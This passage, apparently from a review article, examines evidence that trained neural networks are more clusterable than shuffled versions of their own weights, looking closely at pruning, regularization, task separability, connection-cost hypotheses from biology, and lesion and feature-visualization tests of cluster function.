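Pruning affects the n-cut of an MLP more than dropout does, but most of the effect is due to sparsity. In plain MNIST networks, pruning lowers the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, and it lowers the mean n-cut of the shuffled networks almost as much, from 10.17 to 9.18.

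Unpruned networks trained with L1 regularization are more clusterable than untrained networks but much less clusterable than random shuffles of their own weights. They score 9.06, compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks and 6.50 for their shuffles, where a lower score means more clusterable. Pruning makes the gap between the networks and their shuffles much larger. None of the 20 L1 measurements on MLPs passed the shuffle test, compared with 7 of 20 with L2 regularization.

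The small CNNs are mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles. Excluding unpruned networks with L2 regularization, 3 of the remaining 70 measurements had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, and one or two would be expected by chance. Training does lower the networks' n-cut, so they become more clusterable in absolute terms, but no more than the change in the distribution of their weights would produce anyway. Pruning doesn't help, because it lowers the n-cut of the shuffles more than that of the trained networks.

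The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 rarely passed without both dropout and pruning. With both, 9 of 10 measurements passed (half of the 10 also had L2 regularization), compared with 1 of 40 otherwise. Dropout is normal practice for such networks but pruning isn't, so an ordinary VGG of this kind would probably fail.

Dropout makes the pruned VGGs more clusterable relative to their shuffles in two ways. It lowers their own n-cut from 8.13 to 6.34, and it raises the mean n-cut of their shuffles from 3.60 to 7.98. The second change is larger, and without it the networks trained with dropout would still have been much less clusterable than their shuffles. Their relative clusterability is therefore partly due to the sizes of the weights that dropout produces, which shuffling preserves.

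According to the 2021 paper's text, unpruned VGGs are no more clusterable than newly initialized ones. However, the unpruned VGGs trained with L1 regularization average 5.29, far below the range of 8.45 to 8.63 at initialization.

All six ImageNet models are relatively clusterable, although one of Inception-V3's 100 shuffled versions was more clusterable than the network itself. This is encouraging because other researchers had trained these networks for accuracy, and nobody had pruned them for the experiment. But there is only one network of each kind, and the results don't explain why the large VGGs are relatively clusterable without pruning while the CIFAR-10 ones need it, because the two groups differ in size, data and training.

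### How large is the difference?

For ResNet-50, the difference between the trained network and its shuffles is highly statistically significant but small. The network's n-cut is 4.125, only 1.4% below the shuffles' mean of 4.185. Because the shuffles' standard deviation is 0.001, that gap is about 60 standard deviations. The published standard deviation is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 120.

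ResNet-18 has the largest percentage difference of the six ImageNet models, 7.2%, but the smallest Z-score, only about 2 standard deviations, because its shuffles vary much more. ResNet-50 has the largest Z-score.

Converting Z-scores of this size into probabilities is also unreliable, because it assumes the shuffles' n-cuts follow a bell curve. In the 2020 experiments, some of the distributions had two peaks and others had long right tails, and the researchers had no explanation for either.

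Dividing each n-cut by the number of clusters turns it back into the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves the cluster:

- In a fresh MLP, 85 to 87% of the weight leaves.
- In an MLP trained on MNIST with dropout and pruning, 70% leaves, against 77% in its shuffles.
- In a CIFAR-10 VGG trained with dropout and pruning, 53% leaves, against 66% in its shuffles.
- In ResNet-50, 34.4% leaves, against 34.9% in its shuffles.

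The MLP result in this list is one of the strongest for MLPs, but more than two thirds of a typical cluster's connection weight still goes to other clusters, so it would be hard to study such a cluster on its own. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Those were pruned MLPs divided into four clusters, where roughly half of the weight left the cluster, but the description fits the twelve-cluster result equally well.

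ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 look far less monolithic, with only about a third and a quarter of the weight leaving their clusters, respectively. However, the results are almost the same when their weights are shuffled. Inception's expected n-cut would be 11 if connections ignored the clusters. The trained network's n-cut is 2.906 and the shuffled networks average 2.938, so more than 99% of the drop from 11 remains without the learned arrangement of the weights. Shuffling preserves the layout of the layers and the distribution of weights within them, so these must account for nearly all of the drop. This fits well with a 2021 suggestion by Filan and colleagues that Inception's low n-cut was probably due to its modular architecture, a remark that Filan left out of the 2024 dissertation. For the MLPs with dropout and pruning, the arrangement of the weights accounts for about a third of the corresponding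 drop.

The n-cut also doesn't show how the difference is distributed across clusters, because it is a sum of twelve terms, one per cluster. The pruned dropout MLPs score 0.9 lower than their shuffles. This could mean that every cluster is slightly better separated, or that one cluster is almost detached and the other eleven are hardly better than random. These would be very different findings for someone hoping to divide up the network.

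### Why can shuffles score so low?

Randomly shuffling the weights of pruned L1 networks gives an average score of 2.72, lower than the score of any trained network in the table. The shuffled networks therefore have better clusters, probably because L1 regularization leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones.

Suppose fewer than one in twenty of the surviving weights in a pruned MLP are large, and the rest are negligible. The graph has 1,818 nodes and about 40,000 edges, so there might be 1,818 heavy edges, or an average of two per neuron. If these were scattered as in an ordinary random graph, the chance that a given heavy edge touches no other heavy edge would be about $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. About 33 pairs of neurons would then be strongly connected to each other and almost unconnected to anything else, though the layers would change the exact number. As with the detached groups in the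 L2 networks, the algorithm can make eleven of these pairs into clusters, put everything else in the twelfth, and get a very low n-cut.

In the trained network, large weights are less likely to be isolated. A large weight affects the output only if the neuron before it carries a signal from the image and the neuron after it passes that signal on. Training should therefore join the large weights into chains that run from the pixels to the output scores. These chains will tend to share neurons, forming one well-connected core that is harder to cut into clusters.

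Most of this explanation is inference, though Filan and colleagues say that any unevenness in the weights can induce clusterability, and Filan notes that more weights near zero make it easier to cut light edges while preserving heavy ones. The part about isolated pairs could be checked by looking at cluster sizes in the L1 shuffles. If it is right, most clusters will contain only a few neurons.

If the explanation is correct, failing the shuffle test is poor evidence that a network lacks clusters. An L1 network could contain several large, moderately separate groups and still score as less clusterable than its shuffles, if those have broken into fragments. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which looks for the sub-functions of a task in pruned networks, describes a related ambiguity. A graph can closely resemble random shuffles with the same number of edges when all its units belong to one cluster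 or when each unit is its own cluster, so a network that is indistinguishable from its shuffles might be either.

Tiny groups may also explain the one case where small CNNs were much more clusterable than their shuffles. Unpruned networks trained on MNIST with L2 regularization had an n-cut of 8.05, against 10.25 for their shuffles. A detached group adds nothing to the n-cut, so each one lowers the total by about 1, and two or three would be enough to produce this result. If the detached channels had very small weights, pruning would delete them and the n-cut would rise, as it did, to 10.75. This explanation is a guess, but Filan and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 regularization sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks".

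### Do the researchers' choices affect the answer?

Filan and colleagues retrained the L2 networks that had near-zero n-cuts. This didn't inflate the main result, since more of the L2 networks would presumably have passed the shuffle test without retraining. But it makes the L2 averages hard to interpret, because they describe only the networks that were kept. The paper describes this treatment only for trained networks. If shuffles with detached groups stayed in the comparison, the test was too hard for some networks. The retraining doesn't affect the claim about MLPs without L1 or L2.

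The number of clusters matters more. The 40 pruned MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST all failed the shuffle test with two clusters, but 37 passed with four, all 40 with seven and 39 with ten. To pass, a network had to score below all 320 of its shuffles.

The 2020 preprint's results for MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 complicate this pattern. The researchers had shrunk the photographs to 28×28 pixels and converted them to greyscale, and the networks classified only about 42% of unseen images correctly. The table shows how many of the ten pruned networks in each group were below all 320 shuffles.

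| Clusters | CIFAR-10 MLPs without dropout | CIFAR-10 MLPs with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 7 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Using two clusters gives a negative result for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a positive one for CIFAR-10 without dropout, and using more clusters reverses these results. With four clusters, all ten of the CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles before pruning, and five were after pruning.

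The 2021 paper leaves out these CIFAR-10 MLPs, and its only CIFAR-10 networks are VGGs. Yet it concludes that image-classifying MLPs in general, when trained without L1 or L2 regularization, are reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffles. With the 2020 results included, that holds for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but for CIFAR-10 only with dropout. The CIFAR-10 MLPs were poor classifiers, which may be a good reason to discount them.

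The 320 shuffles may also include only 32 different ones. The preprint lists a p-value for each MNIST and Fashion-MNIST network, from which we can work out how many shuffles scored at least as low as the network. A p-value of 0.065, for example, corresponds to 20 of the 320, and 0.346 corresponds to 110. Every one of these counts is a multiple of ten. That would be very unlikely with 320 independent shuffles, but it would always happen if 32 shuffles were each counted ten times. In that case, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/33, or about 0.03, instead of the reported 0.003. These shuffles were drawn separately from those behind the preprint's main results, so the same problem may or may not affect the counts for four, seven and ten clusters. The result for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST would still hold, because so many networks agree with it.

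### Later measurements

Filan's dissertation repeats the 2021 measurements without adding new networks. Other researchers have since measured modularity in different ways, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the n-cuts above.

*Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022) groups hidden units by how similar they are instead of by the weights between them. Its score measures how much more similar units in the same cluster are than expected by chance. The researchers varied L1 regularization, L2 regularization and dropout, as Filan and colleagues had. They didn't have to choose the number of clusters, because the optimization also finds the best number. In hidden layers of 64 units, the best division rarely had more than six clusters. If something similar holds for weight graphs, asking for twelve clusters may split groups that belong together, but weight graphs and similarity graphs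 are different enough that this is only a suggestion.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares trained networks with each other. As the researchers increased the regularization strength from 0 to 2, networks learning four independent functions became steadily more modular. As a control, they applied the full strength to a linear network without biases that had to copy four inputs to four outputs. Its connections stayed dense, with no visible modules. This shows that the regularization doesn't produce modules in every network, which shuffling the weights of a single trained network couldn't show, but we still don't know how modular a random arrangement of the same weights would look.

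## Where does the clusterability come from?

In 2021, Filan and colleagues tested four possible explanations for why a trained MLP might be more clusterable than its shuffles, mostly by changing what the networks had to learn. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, might produce clusters whatever the data. Pruning might produce them by leaving few connections. Learning might produce them if clusters help a network give the right answers. Finally, the task itself might have parts that different neurons can work on independently.

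### Training on random images

To separate the effect of the optimizer from that of learning, Filan and colleagues made a dataset with nothing to learn. It has 60,000 images of 28×28 random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. A network can get these labels right only by memorizing them, and the usual MLPs couldn't do this. They labeled only 10% of the training images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

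In a second experiment, the researchers trained for 1,000 passes through the data (epochs) instead of 20, in case clusters needed more time to form. The networks still learned nothing. In a third, they cut the dataset to 3,000 images, trained for 100 epochs before pruning and 100 more during pruning, and kept the images in the same order. These changes made memorization possible. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, with twelve clusters.

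| Data and epochs before pruning | Dropout | Training labels correct | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | Mean of shuffles after pruning | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images, 20 epochs | no | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 images, 1,000 epochs | no | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| | yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.30 | 9.31 | 0 of 10 |
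| 3,000 images, 100 epochs | no | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| | yes | 21% | 10.22 | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

Before pruning, the networks that learned nothing are no more clusterable than newly initialized networks, which have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowers their n-cut by almost 1, but randomly shuffling the pruned networks' weights gives equally low values. Sparsity alone therefore greatly increases absolute clusterability but has no visible effect on relative clusterability. A plain MLP trained on MNIST and pruned has an n-cut of 8.88, so roughly two thirds of its drop from the starting value would have happened without any learning.

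The networks that memorized all their labels are clearly more clusterable than their shuffles. The optimizer can't have had more opportunity to change them, because it updated them about 2,400 times before pruning, with 128 images per update, compared with 9,400 times in the first experiment and 469,000 in the second.

The experiment doesn't quite isolate learning, though. Successive updates to the weights presumably add up when a network can learn its data and largely cancel out when it can't. Clusters might therefore result from any process that moves the weights a long way in a consistent direction, even if the network learns nothing from it.

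The memorization result does weaken one of the objections to the shuffle test, that MNIST's black borders leave connection weight unevenly spread over the pixels. Random images have no such border, because every pixel varies in the same way. Yet the memorizing networks score 4.5% below their shuffles, a slightly larger gap than the 3.3% for plain pruned networks on MNIST. Unused pixels can't be the whole explanation. (Some hidden neurons may still end up with much more connection weight than others.)

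The task also has no obvious parts, since nothing in a list of 3,000 arbitrary image-label pairs corresponds to strokes, shapes or kinds of clothing. A network might still divide up the list, with different clusters storing different pairs, but the task gives no reason to expect this.

### How closely does clusterability follow learning?

The dropout networks in the third experiment are harder to interpret. Their accuracy averages 21%, and guessing alone gives 10%, so at most one of the ten can have a perfect score. Yet six of them are more clusterable than all their shuffles. Taken at face value, this result means that partial memorization is enough to produce relative clusterability.

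The 21% accuracy figure may be misleading, however. The dropout networks trained on MNIST reportedly got 96.7% of the training images right and 97.9% of the unseen ones. It would be odd for training accuracy to be lower unless the researchers measured it with dropout still switching off half the neurons. If they did the same here, some of these networks may have memorized many more labels than 21% suggests.

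Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization, and that dropout doesn't promote clusterability when it interferes with memorization. Their evidence was more ambiguous in 2020. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the same three experiments with four clusters and 320 shuffles per network. Again, all ten networks that memorized the labels were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with an average of 1.88 against 2.01. But so were four of the twenty trained for 1,000 epochs on unlearnable data, three of them with dropout. So were three of the ten trained on the small dataset with dropout, although their average accuracy was only 11%.

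Those four passes are unlikely to be luck. Even if only 32 of the 320 shuffles were distinct, as the preprint's p-values elsewhere suggest, four or more of twenty networks would pass by chance about 0.3% of the time. The preprint calls the result "somewhat ambiguous". With twelve clusters, none of the twenty networks in the corresponding experiment passed, so the anomaly may depend on the number of clusters.

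The number of clusters also changes the result before pruning. With twelve clusters, the networks that memorized without dropout score 10.09, just below the range for fresh networks. With four, they score 2.46, just above the fresh networks' range of 2.3 to 2.45, so memorization had made them slightly less clusterable. The published comparisons with shuffles in these experiments all use pruned networks. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that learning followed by pruning makes an MLP more clusterable than its shuffles.

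Learning doesn't guarantee clusterability, even with pruning. The CIFAR-10 MLPs trained without dropout in 2020 mostly failed the shuffle test with four or more clusters, although they correctly classified 65% of their training images. So did the small CNNs, which classified nearly all of MNIST correctly. The 2020 preprint found that n-cut was roughly independent of accuracy among networks with the same dataset and training method, so the more accurate of these networks weren't generally more clusterable.

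### Which connections survive, and how strong are they?

An ordinary shuffle of a pruned network changes both which neurons are connected and which connections are strong. Either change could explain the trained network's lower n-cut.

Filan and colleagues separated them with a second kind of shuffle, which rearranges only the non-zero weights and leaves every zero in place. This preserves the pattern of connections, or topology. These shuffles should have an n-cut as low as the trained network's if its low n-cut comes entirely from the topology, and as high as that of ordinary shuffles if the topology doesn't matter.

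For pruned MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the topology-preserving shuffles score lower than ordinary shuffles, so the surviving connections are already arranged in a clusterable way. The trained networks score lower still, which means that the strong connections also tend to lie inside clusters. With dropout, the topology-preserving shuffles score much lower than the ordinary ones, so much of dropout's effect on relative clusterability comes from which connections survive. The researchers published graphs of these results for a few representative networks, and the fuller data in the preprint show the same pattern.

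This second shuffle is also a stricter control for the unevenness between neurons. Every neuron keeps its number of connections, and neurons that have lost all their connections stay out of the graph in both the trained network and its shuffles. The trained networks are still more clusterable than their shuffles. However, the total weight of a neuron's connections can change, so the control isn't complete.

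Topology and learning are not separate causes, because pruning removes the smallest weights and training determines which weights are small. In the networks that learned nothing, the same pruning schedule left a pattern no more clusterable than a random one. Pruning seems to bring out an arrangement that training has already begun to produce.

### Tasks with two halves

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters come from parts of the network computing different things independently. If so, networks trained on a task that favors independent computation should be more clusterable. To create such a task, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into a single 28×28 image.

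In the "halves-same" version, both digits belong to the same class, which is the image's label. In the "halves-diff" version, the digits are random and the label is the last digit of their sum (the sum modulo 10), so a 7 next to a 5 has the label 2. The researchers also made both versions from Fashion-MNIST, using its class numbers in place of digits. In its "halves-diff" version, trousers (class 1) next to a pullover (class 2) have the label 3.

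A good way for a network to do the sum task is to identify each half separately and combine the answers at the end, so neurons that process the left half don't need input from those that process the right. In the same-class task, a neuron that collects evidence for a 7 can use both halves at once without harm. Filan and colleagues therefore predicted that the sum networks would be more clusterable.

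| Dataset | Task | Pruned | N-cut | Mean of shuffles | Difference | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | same class | no | 10.04 | 10.10 | −0.6% | 2 of 5 |
| | sum | no | 9.87 | 10.31 | −4.2% | 5 of 5 |
| | same class | yes | 8.92 | 9.04 | −1.3% | 3 of 5 |
| | sum | yes | 8.46 | 9.18 | −7.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | same class | no | 9.78 | 9.92 | −1.4% | 4 of 5 |
| | sum | no | 9.88 | 10.25 | −3.6% | 5 of 5 |
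| | same class | yes | 8.45 | 8.80 | −4.0% | 4 of 5 |
| | sum | yes | 8.64 | 9.05 | −4.5% | 5 of 5 |

The prediction holds in all four comparisons when n-cuts are measured relative to those of shuffled networks, though barely for pruned Fashion-MNIST networks, but it holds in absolute terms only for MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST networks that learned sums have higher n-cuts than those that learned the same-class task. They seem more clusterable in relative terms only because their shuffles' n-cuts are higher by an even larger margin. The evidence from MNIST is therefore much better than that from Fashion-MNIST.

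The two tasks also differ in more than separability. Sums are harder: on MNIST, accuracy on unseen images is about 92% for sums and 99% for the other task, and on Fashion-MNIST it is about 72% and 94%. Sums also require the network to do modular arithmetic, which may itself produce structure. An equally difficult task whose parts can't be handled separately would have been a better control. A low n-cut also doesn't show that the clusters correspond to the left and right halves. Showing that takes evidence about what the neurons respond to.

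For CNNs, Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph, and called the datasets "stack-same" and "stack-diff". Side-by-side images wouldn't work well because CNNs apply the same filters at every position and then discard some information about location. The sum networks have lower n-cuts than the same-class networks in all four comparisons, by between 0.12 and 0.38. But only 4 of the 20 measurements on the sum networks are below all their shuffles, all from unpruned networks, compared with none of the 20 for the same-class task. A separable task lowers the n-cuts of the small CNNs, as predicted, but doesn't make them reliably clusterable. The graph of a CNN leaves out the input channels, which may make the two streams harder to detect.

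### Polynomials and mixed datasets

The largest effect came from a task without images. The network receives two random numbers, x and y, and must compute 512 polynomials at once. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the nine terms made by multiplying 1, x or x² by 1, y or y², which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Each term appears in 256 of the polynomials. An efficient network would compute the terms more or less separately and combine them in the output layer.

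Without regularization, all five networks are more clusterable than their shuffles, both before and after pruning. After pruning, they average 8.01, against 9.30 for the shuffles, a gap of 14%. The gap was at most 11% for MLPs that started from the usual random weights and trained on ordinary MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The result also holds with L1 regularization, under which all the image-classifying MLPs failed the test. Pruned polynomial networks trained with L1 score 6.67, against 8.47 for their shuffles. Overall, 28 of the 30 measurements on polynomial networks pass.

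This fits the idea that separable tasks produce clusters, but it's a weak test because there is no comparison task. The polynomial networks have 2 inputs and 512 outputs instead of 784 and 10, and they produce numbers instead of classes. The outputs also differ greatly in size. One of the 512 polynomials has no terms and is always zero, while those that include x²y² take much larger values than most others. The weights into the outputs are probably unequal too, and shuffling would even them out. A control with 512 equally varied functions that share no terms would show how much the shared terms matter.

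At first, Filan and colleagues had hypothesized that different regions of a network process different *types of input*. To test this, they mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of images of white vertical lines on a black background, labeled by the number of lines. In one mixture, every class contained images from both datasets. In the other, classes 0 to 4 came from LINES and classes 5 to 9 from MNIST. If regions specialize by type of input, networks trained on a mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone.

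Networks trained on the mixtures were not the most clusterable. Without dropout, pruned networks average 7.36 on LINES, 7.96 and 8.26 on the two mixtures, and 8.88 on MNIST, where lower values mean more clusterable. The order is the same with dropout. Networks trained on the second mixture are less clusterable than those trained on the first, even though its two types of image never share a label, which should have especially favoured specialization.

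The researchers doubted how far this result generalizes, because LINES is very artificial and dropout networks trained on it classified only 30% of unseen images correctly. The comparison also uses absolute n-cuts without shuffles, so differences in the distribution of weights might hide an effect. Despite these limitations, the experiment tested a definite prediction, which failed.

Later research gives another reason not to expect modules from a separable task alone. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks that had to learn independent functions learned non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise, or when the noise was simply added to the neurons' outputs. That paper looks for visibly separate modules, which is a much higher standard than being a few per cent more clusterable than shuffled networks. A separable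 task may make the weights more clustered without producing separate modules.

If separate computation causes clusters, neurons should specialize before their connections separate. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports this order in recurrent networks. When the networks learned to separate two mixed chaotic signals, functional modularity rose quickly early in training, while structural modularity rose more gradually. A working-memory task gave a similar pattern. But these networks were explicitly constrained to minimize mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another, so the order may differ in an ordinary image classifier. Filan and colleagues measured n-cuts only in untrained networks, just before pruning, and at the end of training, which is too infrequent to show whether specialization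 came first.

### Connection costs and changing goals

A hypothesis from biology led Filan and colleagues to prune. It holds that organisms evolve modular networks because connections, such as nerve fibres, take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this hypothesis with simulated evolution.

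Their networks received patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels as input and had to output whether there was an object on both the left and the right side. They started with random networks and, for 25,000 generations, let the better ones produce more offspring and mutated the offspring at random. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They ran each condition 50 times.

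Clune and colleagues measured modularity by Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in random networks with the same total number of connections. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When they split each network into two modules, the left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks with the cost also performed slightly better.

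The retina task closely resembles the halves data, but its separability alone did not visibly produce modularity. Clune and colleagues found many non-modular networks that performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular ones. Adding a connection cost raised modularity, even on a task that required information from all eight pixels, though less than on the separable task. They also found that random networks with low connection costs tend to be more modular, whatever their performance. Shuffling controls for this same effect of sparsity in trained networks. Sparsity can't easily explain why the modules matched the two sides of the retina.

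In networks trained by gradient descent, the evidence that connection costs produce clusters is mixed. Pruning widens the gap between plain MNIST networks and their shuffles, but it is a crude counterpart to a connection cost because it removes a fixed share of the weights, whereas evolution could trade each connection against performance. L1 regularization is closer, since it penalizes every unit of weight throughout training. It left MLPs far less clusterable than their shuffles on images, but more clusterable on polynomials. These results don't fit a general rule that connection costs produce clusters, but they might fit a rule that connection costs do so when the task is separable.

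Newer evidence for the connection-cost hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by trial and error. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, networks for navigation tasks split into one module for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement as the researchers strengthened a connection cost. When the cost passed a certain threshold, the agents' performance collapsed.

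The main rival hypothesis in biology is that modules evolve because goals keep changing. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed it in 2005 after evolving networks on goals that changed over time but shared the same subproblems. In the retina task, for example, the goal might switch between finding an object on both sides and finding one on either side. A network with separate detectors for left and right only has to change how it combines them. According to Clune and colleagues, such simulations produced modular networks that adapted quickly, while a fixed goal produced non-modular ones. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later derived the effect mathematically in a simple model, in which changing goals can also greatly speed up evolution.

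Clune and colleagues object that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. In their simulations, a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more. Modular networks also adapted faster. They took a median of 3 generations to master the "either side" goal after the "both sides" goal, while networks evolved without a cost took 65.

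Filan and colleagues trained each network on one fixed dataset, so their experiments don't test whether changing goals make networks more clusterable. But they do show that an MLP can become more clusterable than copies of itself with shuffled weights even when its goal stays the same.

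## How can one test whether a cluster has a function of its own?

The n-cut depends only on the weights, so finding out what the clusters do requires other tests. Hod and colleagues tried to measure local specialization, the degree to which parts of a network each perform a comprehensible sub-task.

A person can sometimes check by hand whether a cluster has a function of its own. Hod and colleagues cite a group of neurons that detects cars by combining detectors for car parts, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues found by hand in 2020. This method is too slow for large networks, so Hod and colleagues replaced human judgement with two proxies that a program can calculate, importance and coherence.

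### From an ideal network to two proxies

Both proxies come from an ideal modular network in which good performance requires every sub-task, only one group of neurons performs each sub-task, and each group performs only one sub-task.

A group of neurons is important if removing it harms performance. This is true of a group that performs a sub-task when the network needs every sub-task and has no backups. For example, if such a network adds two digits and one group reads the left digit, removing that group lowers accuracy because the sum depends on the left digit and nothing else in the network can read it.

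A group is coherent if its neurons consistently respond to the same features or serve the same classes. Groups should be coherent if each has only one sub-task and if neurons detect features of the input, as is commonly thought. For example, if a group only processes the left digit, its neurons should all respond to strokes on the left side of the image.

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a dozen copies of one neuron would be coherent without performing an interesting sub-task. Real networks can also break any of the conditions. If two groups both read the left digit, removing either may do no harm, although each has a clear function. Removing a group that only handles sevens with a crossbar would hardly affect overall accuracy, because few images contain such a seven.

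The idea that neurons are feature detectors can also fail, because neurons can perform a sub-task together without responding to a shared feature. Hod and colleagues describe a way to add two digits modulo 10 with 100 hidden neurons, one for each pair of digits. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 from each digit in its pair, so it outputs 1 if both digits are present and 0 otherwise. The 100 neurons jointly perform one well-defined sub-task, but any given pair of digits activates only one of them. Hod and colleagues include this example only to show that their MLPs can compute such sums, not as a counterexample.

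Importance also differs from the similarity that *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* looks for, because a group can be important as a whole even if its neurons have different effects on the output.

### Comparing subclusters with random sets

Removing enough neurons will damage any network, so the tests need a control. Hod and colleagues first cluster the network and split each cluster by layer into subclusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which contains an earlier version of the test, splits clusters for the practical reason that they are so large that removing any set of neurons of that size would do significant damage.

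For each subcluster, Hod and colleagues then draw 19 random subclusters with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They skip subclusters with only one neuron. They also skip subclusters that contain every neuron in their layer, because every random subcluster would be identical to the original.

They do all this for four ways of clustering each network, using either weights or activity, and either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. When they cluster by layer, they set the number of clusters in each layer to match what the network-wide clustering produced there, so that the results are comparable.

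An MLP with 16 clusters and four hidden layers has at most 64 hidden subclusters. If the clustering were meaningless, each would have a one-in-twenty chance of ranking above all its random counterparts, so about three would do so by luck. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence about any particular subcluster.

The 2020 preprint tested individual groups more strictly. A group counted as important only if it contained at least 5% of its layer (13 of 256 neurons) and removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than removing any of 100 random sets did. Hod and colleagues instead test whether a network has more high-ranking subclusters than expected by chance. They present this as a way to screen for groups worth studying, because it doesn't identify what a group does or how groups relate to each other.

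### Measuring the damage from a lesion

Two of the four measures use lesions. To lesion a set of neurons c, Hod and colleagues set the weights into or out of those neurons to zero and run the damaged network on test images. They measure importance by the drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop}(c)=\text{Acc}(\text{whole network})-\text{Acc}(\text{network without }c)$$

They also calculate this drop separately for the images in each class i, written $\Delta_i(c)$, and take the range across classes as a measure of coherence:

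$$\text{range}(c)=\max_i \Delta_i(c)-\min_i \Delta_i(c)$$

If a lesion lowers accuracy by three percentage points on every digit, the overall drop is 3 points and the range across digits is 0. If it lowers accuracy by 30 points on sevens and not at all on other digits, the overall drop is still about 3 points, but the range is 30. The second result would suggest that the lesioned neurons mainly serve to recognise sevens.

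However, the range depends partly on how important the subcluster is. A lesion that does no damage to any class has a range of zero, and a more harmful lesion can affect classes more unequally. A subcluster can therefore seem incoherent only because it is unimportant. The range also depends only on the two most extreme classes, so it's sensitive to noise when a dataset has many classes and few test images for each.

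Zeroing a neuron can also exaggerate its importance. A neuron that outputs 5 for every image carries no information about the image, but the network learned the weights and biases of later neurons with that constant signal present, so removing it may disrupt them. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this by replacing outputs with their averages instead of zero.

The 2020 preprint also used pairs of lesions to study how groups depend on each other. The researchers lesioned two important groups together, X and Y, with Y in a later layer. They counted Y as important given X if lesioning both lowered accuracy by over one percentage point more than lesioning X alone, and by more than lesioning X with any of 50 random sets in place of Y. If Y was important on its own but not given X, they inferred that all the useful information reaching Y came from X. That inference is risky when lesioning X alone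 brings accuracy close to guessing, because accuracy then can't fall much further when Y is lesioned too.

### Computing an image that excites a subcluster

The other two measures use feature visualization, which works on the image and leaves the network unchanged. Software repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activity of chosen neurons. Hod and colleagues ran 100 steps for each subcluster, with random shifts and changes of scale along the way, and maximized the sum of the neurons' absolute values before the ReLU. The visualization score is the value of this sum for the finished image $x^*$:

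$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{j\in c}|a_j(x^*)|$$

Here $a_j(x^*)$ is the value of neuron j before the ReLU. For a CNN, each channel contributes the sum of its absolute values over all positions. If one image can strongly excite a whole subcluster, the neurons in that subcluster probably detect related features.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a neuron without a bias has a weight of 1 on each pixel. A white image gives this neuron a value of 2, so two identical copies of it score 4 together. If the second neuron instead has weights of 1 and −1, its highest value is 1, which it reaches when the first pixel is white and the second is black. The first neuron reaches 2 only when both pixels are white, so no single image gives both neurons their highest values, and together they score at most 2.

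The score also has weaknesses as a measure of coherence. One image can fully excite two unrelated neurons if they respond to different parts of it. Doubling a neuron's weights doubles its contribution, so a set can also score highly just because its weights are large.

Negative values also count toward the score, even though the ReLU turns them into zeros. In the network with 100 neurons for adding digits, a blank input gives every neuron a value of −1, so it scores 100 without activating any of them, while a real pair of digits scores only 82. Hod and colleagues use values before the ReLU because they expect the size of a negative value to carry information about whether a feature is present.

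For the last measure, they feed the finished image back into the network, which assigns a probability $p_i$ to each class, and calculate the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability, 0.69 if two classes share it equally, and 2.30 if all ten do. Low entropy suggests that the subcluster is coherent with respect to class. A group of edge detectors could have both a high visualization score and high entropy, because edges help recognise every class.

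These images look unlike anything in the training data, so a confident answer may not be meaningful. This also applies to random subclusters, which is one reason to compare entropies instead of interpreting them directly.

### How the Fisher statistic combines the ranks

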